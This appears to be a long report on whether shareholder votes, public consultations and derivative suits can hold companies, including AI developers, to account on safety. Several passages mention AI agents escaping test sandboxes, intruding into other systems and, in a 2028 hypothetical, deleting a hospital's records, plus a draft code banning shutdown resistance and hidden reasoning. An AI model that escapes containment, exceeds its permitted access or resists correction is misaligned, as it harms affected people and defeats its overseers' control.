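In the 1990s boards mostly ignored nonbinding proposals, even those that passed. Shareholders of the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb voted six years in a row to have every director stand for election annually, and the board did nothing. Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben's *Board of Directors’ Responsiveness to Shareholders* examines 620 governance proposals that won a majority of the votes cast between 1997 and 2004. Boards implemented 31.1% of them within a year and 50.3% eventually.

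Boards became much more responsive to nonbinding votes between 1997 and 2003. In 1997, 31 shareholder proposals won a majority at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, and boards implemented five of them (16%) within a year. In 2003, 156 won a majority and boards implemented 66 (42%).

The board had actively opposed the proposal before the vote in all but two of the 620 cases, so implementing it meant changing course. But the vote may not have been the reason, because the increase came after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, when boards were under pressure from many sources to improve their governance.

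Within the sample, a proposal with 70% support was 10% more likely to be adopted than one with 55%, other things being equal. Boards also responded more to unions and institutional investors than to other proponents, and there was some evidence that they followed similar companies that had recently made the same change. Having more independent directors made no measurable difference. Ertimur and colleagues acknowledge that support may partly reflect a proposal's quality, in which case boards may have been responding to good ideas as well as to pressure.

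Outside directors whose boards implemented a shareholder proposal that had passed were about one-fifth less likely to lose their seats, and about one-fifth less likely to lose seats at other companies. When the proposal had at least 70% support, they were one-third less likely to lose their seats at their own company. Boards that listen to shareholders may be better in other ways too, so these figures do not prove that refusing to implement a proposal causes directors to lose seats. Still, concern for their reputations could lead directors to act on a vote even when no activist is threatening to replace them.

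Boards may also adopt bad proposals. Gantchev and Giannetti (2020) find that proposals from the most active individual sponsors are less likely to win a majority, but that ill-informed ones occasionally pass and directors may implement them to protect their reputations. In AI safety, for instance, shareholders might vote for a developer to publish every result of a dangerous-capability test, but publishing some results could help people misuse the model.

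A vote can also have consequences when the board wins it. ISS expects companies to engage with shareholders if an executive pay vote gets less than 70% support, and may oppose them the next year if they do not. Dey, Starkweather and White (2023) found that companies below this threshold substantially increased their contact with shareholders and adjusted pay to address the concerns they heard. AI proposals have no equivalent threshold, and most would fall far below any that proxy advisers would likely set.

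### What close votes can show

Companies where proposals pass differ from those where proposals fail, and may have worse managers or more demanding investors. To separate the effect of the vote from these differences, some researchers use a regression discontinuity design, which compares proposals that barely pass with those that barely fail. A company where a proposal got 50.5% of the vote should be much like one where it got 49.5%, so any difference in what happens next can be attributed to the result.

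*The Vote Is Cast* (Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe, 2012) compares companies where a governance proposal narrowly passed with those where one narrowly failed. Many of the proposals were to remove takeover defences. On the day of the vote, shares in the companies where a proposal passed returned about 1.3% more, after adjusting for market movements. Boards do not implement every proposal that passes, so the estimated gain from adopting one was larger, at 2.8% of the company's value. *Does the Director Election System Matter?* (Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch, 2013) uses the same approach for proposals that would require directors to win a majority of votes to be elected, and finds gains of 1.43% to 1.60% around the meeting.

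Flammer (2015), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, extended the method to social and environmental proposals, the category that includes most AI requests. Narrowly passing one raised the share price by about 0.92%, and raised the probability that the company would implement it by about 52 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the estimated effect of implementation:

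0.92% ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.77%.

The 52-point estimate matters more here than the share price because it suggests that winning a vote can change what a board does, even on a social issue. But few social proposals get close to 50% of the vote, so the estimate depends on a small number of close votes.

In *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?*, Bach and Metzger (2019) raised a serious objection to this method. They found that among shareholder proposals from 2003 to 2016, the number of results dropped sharply just above 50%. Management won close votes far more often than chance would explain. Managers can usually see how votes are coming in before the meeting, while proponents usually can't, so managers know when it is worth lobbying a few large investors.

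Suppose ten proposals are each on track to pass with 51% of the vote, and managers strongly oppose five of them. If managers persuade enough investors to defeat those five, the five that pass are the ones managers objected to least, which boards would have been more likely to adopt anyway. Comparing them with the five that narrowly failed would exaggerate how much passing affects what boards do.

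*Density Discontinuity Regression* (2025) points to a similar problem in its analysis of 30,566 management proposals from 2003 to 2015. It lists ways managers can avoid a narrow defeat, such as soliciting votes or withdrawing a proposal that looks likely to fail. The number of results jumped at 50%, but the jump was substantially weaker for advisory matters, including executive pay and routine director elections, than for binding ones. Managers may try less hard when the result does not bind them, although votes on matters such as approving the auditor are rarely close enough to require the effort.

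These studies are also hard to apply to AI proposals because they estimate the effect of crossing 50%. They provide almost no evidence on whether a board behaves differently after a 15% vote than after a 5% one.

### Why safety requests may fare differently

Ertimur and colleagues left out social and environmental proposals because their sponsors may have aims other than increasing shareholder value. None of these proposals won a majority between 2002 and 2004. Directors who ignore a 60% vote for annual elections defy most of the company's investors, but after a 12% vote on AI they can correctly say that most votes agreed with the board.

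Outsiders can also easily check whether a board has adopted annual elections, because the change appears in the charter or bylaws and on the next ballot. If Amazon promised to isolate its AI agents better, investors would struggle to tell whether it had. It could write a stricter policy but exempt urgent tests, or follow the policy's wording while its agents gained access to more tools. A board that wants credit for a change without the expense can therefore get it more easily on safety than on election rules.

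Annual elections make directors less secure but cost the company almost no revenue, whereas longer testing reduces sales. Investors who support a report on testing may not support a delay for more testing. If longer testing lowered profits, directors could not count on the career benefits that followed the governance reforms.

On the other hand, directors and managers have an unusually strong personal interest in refusing requests about takeover defences and pay. Few directors would lose their jobs because the company let in an outside auditor. A modest safety measure that prevents an expensive accident might also benefit shareholders. Boards may therefore be willing to grant cheap safety requests even after a low vote, and could refuse expensive ones that win much more support.

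### Concessions before a vote

A company can settle an AI proposal before shareholders vote on it. Levit (2018), in *Soft Shareholder Activism*, finds that private talks with a company are more effective when investors can threaten a public campaign. Filing a proposal is a fairly easy way to make such a threat, since the dispute will go before every shareholder unless the two sides reach an agreement.

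Disney's case fits this account. After SEC staff refused to let it exclude the AFL-CIO's proposal, Disney promised to disclose more about its use of AI, and the union federation withdrew the proposal. Comcast made a similar promise. Cavé and colleagues think these companies may have expected substantial support for the proposals, given the results elsewhere. But after the 2023 Hollywood strikes, both companies already had a reason to explain themselves to their workers and the public.

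UnitedHealth, a health insurer, made a more detailed promise. In March 2024 SHARE, the Canadian investor group behind the Shopify proposal, announced that it was withdrawing its proposal at UnitedHealth because the company would report in the next quarter on its ethical guidelines, its limits on AI and how people could complain. UnitedHealth's sustainability report in May included a section on responsible AI, which described its uses of the technology, its governance and an independent assessment of its programme. Given the timing and subject, the proposal probably influenced the report. But UnitedHealth also had another reason to reassure people, because patients' families had sued it in November 2023 over an algorithm that they said it used to deny care.

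Ertimur and colleagues warn against treating such settlements as victories over a reluctant board. The board may have already decided to do what the proponent wants, may want to stay on good terms with a large investor, or may think the concession will have little effect and prefer to avoid the publicity of a vote. Disclosing more about AI was probably an easy concession for all three companies.

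### Reports that follow a vote

*Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Makinde and Lee published by SHARE, counts about 55 AI-related proposals in the US and Canada in 2024 and 2025. Even if a company publishes what shareholders requested in a proposal, the vote may not be the reason.

In July 2023 Microsoft signed voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report publicly on its models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. That December, about 21% of votes at the company supported a shareholder request for a report on AI-generated misinformation. The following May, Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report, which covered how it builds and tests AI products. The vote may not have prompted the report, since Microsoft had already promised to publish much of this information.

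Apple joined the same commitments in July 2024, five months after 37.5% of shareholder votes backed a request for a report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. It had also just announced Apple Intelligence, its generative AI features, and most of its main competitors had signed the commitments a year earlier. Either fact would explain Apple's decision at least as well as the vote.

Apple disclosed little in the first months after signing the White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 against 30 measures drawn from the commitments. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and OpenAI highest, at 83.3%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, and the measures differ from what its shareholders had requested, so the score does not show that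 it ignored them. But Apple was still not one of the more open companies after a large minority of its shareholders had voted for the request.

### Votes that companies did not act on

Alphabet's shareholders voted in 2022 and 2023 on requests from Trillium, a socially responsible investment firm, for more information about the company's algorithms. Evidently unsatisfied, Trillium asked Alphabet in 2024 to amend the audit committee's charter to make the committee responsible for AI. Shareholders voted on a similar request in 2026, which suggests that Alphabet had still not made the change. The 2026 request received only 3.7% support, which gave the company little reason to act on it.

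Amazon's board opposed the request about data centres and climate targets when it returned to the ballot in 2026, saying the company already published the relevant information. After the vote, Amazon pointed out that support had fallen, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026). The fall was less than two percentage points.

Makinde and Lee report that 53.6% of independent votes at Meta in 2024 favoured a proposal for annual reports on misinformation from generative AI. Despite this majority, Meta weakened one of its main defences against misinformation in January 2025 by ending its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. The decision was not a direct answer to the proposal, since the programme covered users' posts in general and the decision came amid a change of government.

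Kelly Poole of As You Sow, one of the groups behind the data centre proposals, told Insurance Journal that the percentage of votes matters less than the chance to signal concern and educate other investors. That may be true over many years, but it is hard to disprove because almost any later change could be attributed to the signal.

### New disclosure and changed practice

Amazon's handling of its facial recognition software is a rare case of a large AI company clearly changing its conduct after shareholders voted on the subject. Investors first asked for a report on the software in 2019. On 10 June 2020, two weeks after that year's annual meeting, Amazon banned police from using the software for one year, and it later extended the ban indefinitely.

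The votes were probably not the main reason Amazon changed its practice. Police in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd in late May, protests had spread across the country, and two days before Amazon's announcement IBM had said it was leaving the facial recognition business. Years of proposals may have made Amazon's directors more familiar with the issue, but the timing suggests the protests mattered more. In 2024 Harrington Investments was still submitting its proposal for a report, so the change had not satisfied the request for disclosure.

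The AI settlements and reports of 2024, by contrast, mainly produced new documents. A document can lead to safer conduct if writing it forces managers to find out what their staff do, or if investors can later hold the company to it. But it can also just describe existing practice more flatteringly. Hong notes the concern that voluntary disclosure of AI principles can amount to "marketing window dressing" without any substantive change.

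Readers may learn particularly little about security from published information. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Apple, a score of zero for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to copy a model. They point out that a company may have good reason to keep its security practices private, so a zero may mean that its security is poor or only that it hasn't disclosed its practices. A company could also raise its score by publishing measures it has had for years.

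The Canadian group Investors for Paris Compliance set out to test whether shareholder pressure could enforce the voluntary net-zero commitments of Canada's banks and largest emitters. In May 2026 it announced that it was closing, having concluded that this approach "only works at the margins" without broader legal and regulatory action. AI developers' safety frameworks are also largely voluntary, and outsiders find them harder to check than emissions.

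A proponent who wants to know whether a vote has changed safety practice could ask for figures that an outside auditor can verify. If shareholders at Amazon voted for better isolation of AI agents, for example, the company could publish how many agents got past their network restrictions per thousand test runs in the year before and the year after the vote. The tests would have to be comparable, since a company could lower the number by running easier ones. The vote would be a plausible cause if the rate fell at Amazon but not at developers whose shareholders held no such vote. If the rate fell everywhere, a new regulation or better software would be a more likely cause.

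## Votes by savers, users and the public

Savers who invest through a fund, and people who own no shares, have had other chances to give a verdict on technology companies. Index funds let some savers choose how their part of the fund votes, Facebook let users vote on its rules between 2009 and 2012, and AI developers have asked members of the public how models should behave. Fund managers and companies had to act on the answers only when they had promised to, and they could usually withdraw the promise.

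### How index funds pass votes to savers

Vanguard, one of the largest managers of index funds, began offering some investors a choice of voting policy in 2023. Each investor picks a policy from a menu, and the fund follows that policy when voting the investor's proportionate share of its stock at every company it holds. Investors cannot choose how to vote on individual proposals. Vanguard (2025) lists that year's policies and the share of participating assets under each.

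| Policy | Share of participating assets |
| --- | --- |
| Vanguard's own policy | 35% |
| Vote as the company's board recommends | 24% |
| Egan-Jones "wealth-focused" policy | 23% |
| Glass Lewis environmental, social and governance (ESG) policy | 18% |
| Copy how other shareholders vote ("mirror voting") | 0.5% |

None of the five policies is specifically about AI safety. A saver who wanted more disclosure about AI would probably have done best with the ESG policy, while one who followed boards' recommendations would have opposed almost every AI proposal.

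Few savers take part. By July 2025, about 82,000 had chosen a policy, or 2% of the 4 million who could. The scheme expanded to about 22 million investors in February 2026 (Vanguard, 2026), and by September more than half a million had made a choice, according to Vanguard. That is still only a little over 2% of those eligible.

The scheme therefore has little effect on any one vote. Suppose a Vanguard fund owns 10 million Amazon shares, and the ESG policy supports a proposal on AI testing that all the other policies oppose. In 2025 about 3.4% of eligible assets took part in the scheme, and 18% of those assets were under the ESG policy. At those rates the fund would cast about 61,000 votes for the proposal and more than 9.9 million against.

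The scheme also weights each saver's choice by the amount invested. Among investors who held their funds directly through Vanguard, those with less than $100,000 put 40% of their participating assets under the ESG policy, while those with more than $5 million put 13% under it. Counting one vote per saver would probably have shown more support for the policy.

A fund that offers this choice has to vote as the saver directs, but it decides which options the saver can choose from. In 2025, for example, Vanguard removed an option not to vote. In a nonbinding ballot, the company has no more duty to act on these votes than on any others.

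On 2 December 2026, the SEC encouraged fund managers to reconsider how they vote. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that new guidance lets firms that run index funds stop voting, abstain or hand the decision to clients. The firms need the client's informed consent, but National Law Review's *SEC Supplements Proxy Voting Guidance for Investment Advisers* notes that a fund's board may give it on the fund's behalf. A fund might therefore stop voting without asking its savers.

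Proponents of AI proposals could gain if the largest managers stopped voting, because those managers seem to have voted against most such proposals. For example, if funds with 20% of the votes had opposed a proposal that got 18%, its support would rise to 22.5% without their votes.

The guidance also allows mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as other shareholders. This would leave the percentages unchanged. Meta's 2025 proposal on AI training data got 9.93% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta*. A fund that mirrored all the votes, including the founders', would have cast about 90% of its shares against the proposal, whatever its own savers thought.

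### Assemblies and AI representatives

"Investor assemblies" are meant to give savers a voice without requiring millions of them to study ballots. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) describes this proposal from Luigi Zingales and others, in which about 150 randomly selected investors would discuss ethical trade-offs and write voting guidelines for the fund.

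Fulay and colleagues' own proposal is for a language model to predict how each saver would vote, using the saver's stated preferences. The fund would add up the predictions, weighting each by the saver's share of the fund's money:

estimated support = *v*₁*p*₁ + *v*₂*p*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where *v* is a saver's share of the money and *p* is the predicted probability that the saver would support the proposal. If three savers own 50%, 30% and 20% of a fund, and the model puts their chances of supporting an audit at 90%, 40% and 20%, estimated support is 61%. The fund could cast 61% of its votes in favour, or all of them.

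The model might also try to predict how savers would vote if they had time to study the issue. Such a prediction would be hard to check, because most savers will never study the issue. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may be less accurate for some groups and that savers may lose interest once a model votes for them. In a vote on an AI company's safety record, there would also be a conflict of interest if that company had made the model.

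### PensionBee's surveys and the recorded votes

PensionBee, a British online pension provider, chooses a voting policy for its customers. Since 2023 it has applied ISS's socially responsible investment policy to three plans that hold about 85% of its assets, according to PensionBee (2024). It surveys customers every year to check that the policy still reflects their views, but the results do not bind PensionBee or the companies in its plans.

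In 2024 PensionBee also asked savers about AI proposals that were going to a vote at large technology companies. *Shareholders of tech giants fail to address pension savers' concerns surrounding AI* (White, 2024) reports that 68% backed proposals asking Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of generative AI. The proposals won 17% of the vote at Meta and 18% at Alphabet. PensionBee concluded that shareholders' votes did not reflect savers' views.

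The figures count different things, so they do not support that conclusion. PensionBee counted people, while the companies counted share votes, and the founders of both companies had more than half of those. Makinde and Lee's figure for the misinformation proposal at Meta is 53.6% of independent votes, so leaving out the founders' votes removes most of the gap there. At Alphabet, where the founders had about 51% of the votes, 18% overall equals about 37% of the other votes if everyone voted, and more if some did not.

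It is also unclear whom PensionBee surveyed for the 68% figure. White attributes it to PensionBee customers, but a footnote suggests it came from 1,000 UK residents with pensions. The same release reports a separate survey of 378 customers, 72% of whom wanted shareholders to use their votes to influence how technology companies use AI. Neither group was a sample of Meta's or Alphabet's shareholders.

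The results for Amazon are also inconsistent. White reports 45% support for a proposed board committee on AI, compared with 10% in the recorded vote. A month earlier, Financial IT's *Pension Savers Call for Transparency and Accountability in AI Practices* (2024) had reported PensionBee's figure for the same proposal as 68%.

The wording of a survey can greatly affect its results. PensionBee's February 2024 customer survey explained mainly the proponents' case for each proposal, whereas shareholders also receive the board's reasons for opposing it. The survey's results show only votes for and against. PensionBee's summary of the generative AI proposal was also broader than the original, which was about misinformation and disinformation, as PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation at Meta* records.

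A later poll shows how much a "don't know" option matters. In PensionBee's 2025 poll on Meta's use of data for AI, just over 50% supported a shareholder proposal for a report, 14% opposed it and 36% were unsure or did not know enough (*Call for Meta accountability grows as Brits back AI data risk review*, 2025). Excluding the undecided group, support would have been about 78%. The 68% from 2024 may therefore include many people who had no firm opinion.

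The surveys are still some evidence that British savers like the idea of more disclosure about AI. PensionBee can act on that through its own votes. In 2026 it supported the proposals on data centres and climate targets at Meta and Alphabet (PensionBee, *Pension savers left wanting more from tech giants following recent AGM results*, 2026).

### Facebook's votes on its own rules

In 2009 Facebook, now part of Meta, promised users a binding vote on some changes to its terms and privacy policy. According to *A Democracy called Facebook?*, a proposed change went to a vote if it attracted at least 7,000 comments. The result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part and advisory otherwise.

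Facebook held its first vote in April 2009, on its new terms. Users approved them, but turnout was far below the roughly 60 million votes needed to make the result binding. Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said the company would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. The threshold was still 30% of users in 2012, when Facebook had grown so much that a binding result required about 300 million votes.

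Of Facebook's next eleven proposed changes, only two attracted enough comments for a vote. In June 2012, 342,632 people voted on a new privacy policy and terms, and 87% wanted to keep the old ones. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces Facebook's announcement that it would adopt the changes anyway, because turnout was a tiny fraction of its 900 million users.

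Facebook's last user vote, in December 2012, was on proposed changes that included abolishing the voting system. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reports an audited result in which 589,141 of the 668,872 voters, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing rules. Turnout was about 0.07%, and the result would have been binding only if some 450 times as many people had voted. Facebook adopted the changes, ending user voting.

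Critics had called the process "democracy theatre" from the beginning. During one of the 2012 votes, a commentator at the Oxford Internet Institute argued that Facebook had designed the vote to miss the quorum, because it notified only the 2 million or so users who had "liked" its governance page. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that the 30% threshold and one-week voting period were hard to meet, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*.

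Better publicity would probably not have been enough. In December Facebook told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds, according to Schrage, then a Facebook vice-president. About twice as many people voted as in June, but turnout was still under 0.1%. Most users had little reason to compare two long legal documents when their own vote was so unlikely to matter.

A quorum can also give one side a reason not to vote. Suppose 25% of users will vote against a change and 10% would vote for it. If both groups vote, turnout is 35%, which meets the quorum, and the change loses. If the supporters don't vote, turnout is 25%, which is too low, so the result is only advisory and the company can go ahead with the change.

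Facebook followed its rules throughout, but its promise was weak because the company had set the quorum itself and could change the policies containing the promise whenever turnout was low. Schrage claimed that users' comments had more effect than their votes and had led Facebook to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliates.

### What low turnout does to a result

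The 88% in Facebook's final vote does not show what most users wanted. Suppose 60% of a service's users mildly favour a change, 40% strongly oppose it, and the opponents are ten times as likely to vote. About 87% of the votes would then be against the change.

| Opinion | Users | Turnout | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For the change | 600,000 | 0.5% | 3,000 |
| Against the change | 400,000 | 5% | 20,000 |
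| Total | 1,000,000 | 2.3% | 23,000 |

The company would report that 87% of voters opposed a change that most users supported. Raising turnout would not necessarily correct this. If ten times as many people on each side voted, turnout would rise to 23% and the result would still be 87% against. The distortion comes from the difference in turnout between the two sides, although low overall turnout leaves more room for that difference.

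Even a vote that met Facebook's 30% quorum would have left a lot of uncertainty about what users as a whole thought. If exactly 30% of users had voted and 88% of them had opposed the change, opponents could have made up anywhere from 26% to 96% of all users, depending on the views of non-voters.

A random sample of just 1,000 users would normally come within about three percentage points of the true 60%, provided that everyone answered. If opponents were much more likely to answer, the survey would be biased in the same way as the vote. Good survey organisations reduce this risk by following up people who do not reply and weighting the answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and income.

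### What AI developers have asked the public

AI developers have mostly recruited participants instead of holding open votes. In an early exercise in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants voted on proposed rules, and could add their own, through Polis, an online platform for finding patterns of agreement.

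Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the organisers condensed the answers into 75 principles and compared them with 58 that Anthropic already used. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's principles. It kept its own principles, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024 it said it had added one from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

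OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI later recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers from its models. Each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI compared these rankings with those a model produced by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time.

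Where participants disagreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, researchers and AI models drafted changes to it. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It said it was less likely to accept changes to the Model Spec's highest-authority rules, which users cannot override, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

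One reason for that caution was that participants judged each answer separately and did not have to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule on political content would make mass manipulation easier. They also had to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI has since said it is still investing in such exercises.

Meta has used deliberation more than the other developers. Working with Stanford University, it held a community forum on generative AI in 2023 for about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They read briefing materials, talked in small online groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. Meta published the results but had not promised to follow them.

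Microsoft's AI division opened its draft code of conduct to public consultation in September 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the draft prohibits models from resisting correction or shutdown, expanding their scope without permission, adopting goals that nobody gave them, or hiding their reasoning from human auditors. All four constraints apply to the model, so a commenter who wanted to know which Microsoft executive could halt a release would have had to raise that separately.

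The other exercises had the same limitation, because participants judged how a model should behave, not whether the company had behaved safely. Ranking four answers about a political dispute gives someone no way to say how long OpenAI should test a model, or whether it responded well when its agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Asking the public how much risk is acceptable would come closer to a public verdict on safety practices. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that Google had done so when setting the thresholds in its safety framework. It scored Google 10% for consulting the public and regulators on acceptable risk, based on Google's use of research and industry forums.

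### Choosing a method for a verdict on safety

No frontier developer appears to have put its own safety record to a public vote. The main proposals for outside checks in 2025 and 2026 rely on experts instead. For example, Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor inside each laboratory with authority to halt certain actions. An organiser who wanted the public's verdict could choose among three broad methods.

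| | Open vote | Representative survey | Randomly chosen panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turnout | Often tiny, and dominated by people with strong opinions | The organiser sets the sample size, but many people may not reply | Most who join finish, but many decline the invitation |
| Manipulation | Campaigns and fake accounts can swing the result | The organiser can slant the wording | The organiser can slant the briefing or choice of experts |
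| Expertise | Voters need not know anything about the issue | Respondents have minutes to think | Members have days to study evidence and question experts |
| Legitimacy | Everyone can take part | The sample resembles the public, but nobody chose it | Members resemble the public and hear the arguments, but almost everyone else has no say |

An open vote seems the worst choice for judging a developer. A company with hundreds of millions of users could use its own product to urge them to vote in its favor, and its AI agents or an opponent's could cast huge numbers of votes. Requiring proof of identity would make fraud harder but would also discourage people from voting.

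Surveys can show what the public will tolerate. For example, a survey could ask whether a developer should release a model when its tests cannot rule out that the model would help someone build a weapon. Surveys are much less useful for finding out whether the developer followed its safety framework, because that is a question of fact and most respondents will not have seen the evidence.

A panel of members of the public could study the evidence before giving a verdict. Fulay and colleagues point out that governments have used citizens' assemblies on subjects as divisive as abortion and electoral reform. They also warn that people who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline, and that powerful companies may try to influence the members. A panel is too small to measure opinion precisely, so its reasons would be more useful than its percentages. If 60% of the public would agree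 with a statement after studying it, the share agreeing on a random panel of 150 could easily be anywhere from 52% to 68%.

A panel judging OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion would need to know what engineers saw in May, who decided that it was not urgent and what had changed since. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories record each major decision and publish a summary of who made it, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. With that summary and an auditor's report, 150 people could reasonably judge whether the response was adequate. They could meet again a year later to judge whether OpenAI had kept its promises. A larger survey could then test whether the rest of the public found their reasons convincing.

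OpenAI would have no legal duty to set up such a panel or to follow its verdict. It could promise to publish a reply within 60 days, or to keep a certain kind of test suspended until the panel was satisfied. Facebook's users lost their vote because the company could rewrite its promise by itself. A developer could make its promise harder to withdraw by putting it in a contract with an outside organisation, which could sue if the developer broke it.

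## How a derivative suit over safety works

In a derivative suit, a shareholder asks a judge to make directors or officers repay the company for a loss they caused. Companies cannot disregard a court the way they can a shareholder vote or a citizens' panel. Judges dismiss many of these suits before anyone has questioned a director under oath.

The suit compensates the company and does nothing directly for people injured by a safety failure. *Caremark's Butterfly Effect*, by Aneiros and Woody, illustrates this with the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Shareholders, rather than the victims' families, brought the derivative suit against Boeing's directors in Delaware, and they sued over Boeing's own losses. Fortune (2021) reported that the judge, Morgan Zurn, acknowledged that this might seem callous but wrote that corporate law recognises "another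 set of victims: Boeing as an enterprise, and its stockholders".

If a developer released a dangerous model and never had to pay for the harm, its shareholders would have little to sue over. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2025) raises open questions, including how to calculate damages when a company has profited from evading regulation.

### Owning the shares and getting the records

Suppose that in March 2028 an AI agent escapes from one of Amazon's tests and deletes a hospital's records. Amazon pays the hospital $300 million, and a shareholder suspects the directors ignored warnings about the tests. To bring a derivative suit under Delaware law, she must have owned Amazon stock at the time of the alleged wrongdoing, so someone who bought shares after reading about the hospital could not sue. She must also remain a shareholder until the case ends.

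This rule stops people from buying stock in order to sue, but it also protects newly listed developers from claims about their past conduct. Members of the public could first buy Anthropic shares on 19 November 2026, so they generally cannot sue over the test intrusions the company found that summer. Employees and private investors who already held stock at that time could sue over them.

The Amazon shareholder would next ask for company records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. She needs some credible evidence of possible wrongdoing, and a news report or a regulator's findings may be enough. Before 2025, judges sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when the formal records were inadequate. In March 2025 Delaware limited shareholders to a set of mostly formal documents, including board minutes and the materials directors received. If the company keeps proper minutes,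 a shareholder who wants anything else must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

The change affects some safety claims more than others. If Amazon's directors had never discussed how the company isolates its agents, the minutes would still show that. But if an executive had warned one director in a text message, the shareholder might never find out. Shapira quotes a Delaware judge in a 2023 Walmart case: "Sophisticated and well-advised individuals do not formally document bad faith decisions".

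The 2025 law also made it harder to challenge deals with controlling shareholders and strengthened the presumption that a listed company's independent directors have no personal interest in a deal. Those provisions matter most when a founder is on both sides of a transaction and much less when shareholders accuse a board of neglecting safety.

### Why the board usually decides whether to sue

Any claim against the directors over the hospital payment belongs to Amazon, so Amazon's board normally decides whether to bring it. The shareholder can formally ask the board to sue, which is called making a demand. But in Delaware, making a demand concedes that the board is fit to decide, and judges nearly always respect the board's refusal to sue. Most plaintiffs therefore make no demand and try to show that one would have been futile.

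The current test for demand futility comes from *United Food v. Zuckerberg* (2021). Facebook had planned to create non-voting shares in 2016, much as Meta's board did again in October 2026, and dropped the plan after shareholders sued. A pension fund then tried to make the directors repay what that lawsuit had cost the company. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the fund's case and set out three questions for a judge to ask about each director:

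1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such a likelihood of liability?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half the board, the shareholder can sue without making a demand. On a board of twelve, she needs six directors. Perhaps one had a large bonus that depended on the model's release date, and another owes his career to the first. For the other four, she would probably have to show a substantial likelihood that they are liable for ignoring the warnings. In a safety case, the dispute over who may sue therefore tends to be about whether the directors did anything wrong.

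The directors will ask the judge to dismiss the case on this ground before the shareholder can get documents and testimony from them. The judge assumes that the specific facts in the shareholder's complaint are true and draws reasonable inferences in her favour, but the shareholder has to find those facts in public sources and the Section 220 records. In a later suit against Boeing's directors, over an accident in January 2024, the plaintiffs asked for documents that Boeing had already produced in a related federal case. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that Zurn refused the request. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility*, on Mondaq, Boeing had pointed out that the plaintiffs had said its records gave them "more than enough information".

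### If the suit survives

A board that loses the motion to dismiss can still try to regain control of the case by appointing a special litigation committee of directors with no stake in the dispute. The committee investigates and may then ask the judge to end the suit. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), it has to prove that it is independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions. Even if it does, the judge may decide that continuing the suit is in the company's interests.

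In 2003 a Delaware judge refused to let a committee of two Stanford professors end a suit over insider trading at Oracle, because the defendants included another Stanford professor and important donors to the university. An AI developer could face the same problem, since some of the people best qualified to assess its tests may have worked for it or received its research funding.

If no committee ends the suit, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Most cases that reach this stage settle, and a judge must approve the settlement because it also binds shareholders who took no part. If the case goes to trial, a judge of the Court of Chancery hears it without a jury, and the shareholder must prove the claims she previously only had to allege.

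Aneiros and Woody note that a company typically cannot reimburse its directors for what they pay in a derivative settlement or judgment. Insurance, however, greatly reduces the directors' personal risk. Insurers paid the settlement over the 737 MAX crashes, according to Exame's *O caso Boeing 737 MAX levou conselheiros aos tribunais* (2026).

### How the business judgment rule protects a careless decision

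A shareholder can rebut the business judgment rule's presumption in favour of directors by showing that they were grossly negligent in gathering information, that at least half of them had conflicts of interest, or that they acted in bad faith. She can also show that the decision wasted the company's assets, meaning that no reasonable person could have thought it worthwhile. If she rebuts the presumption, the directors must usually prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company.

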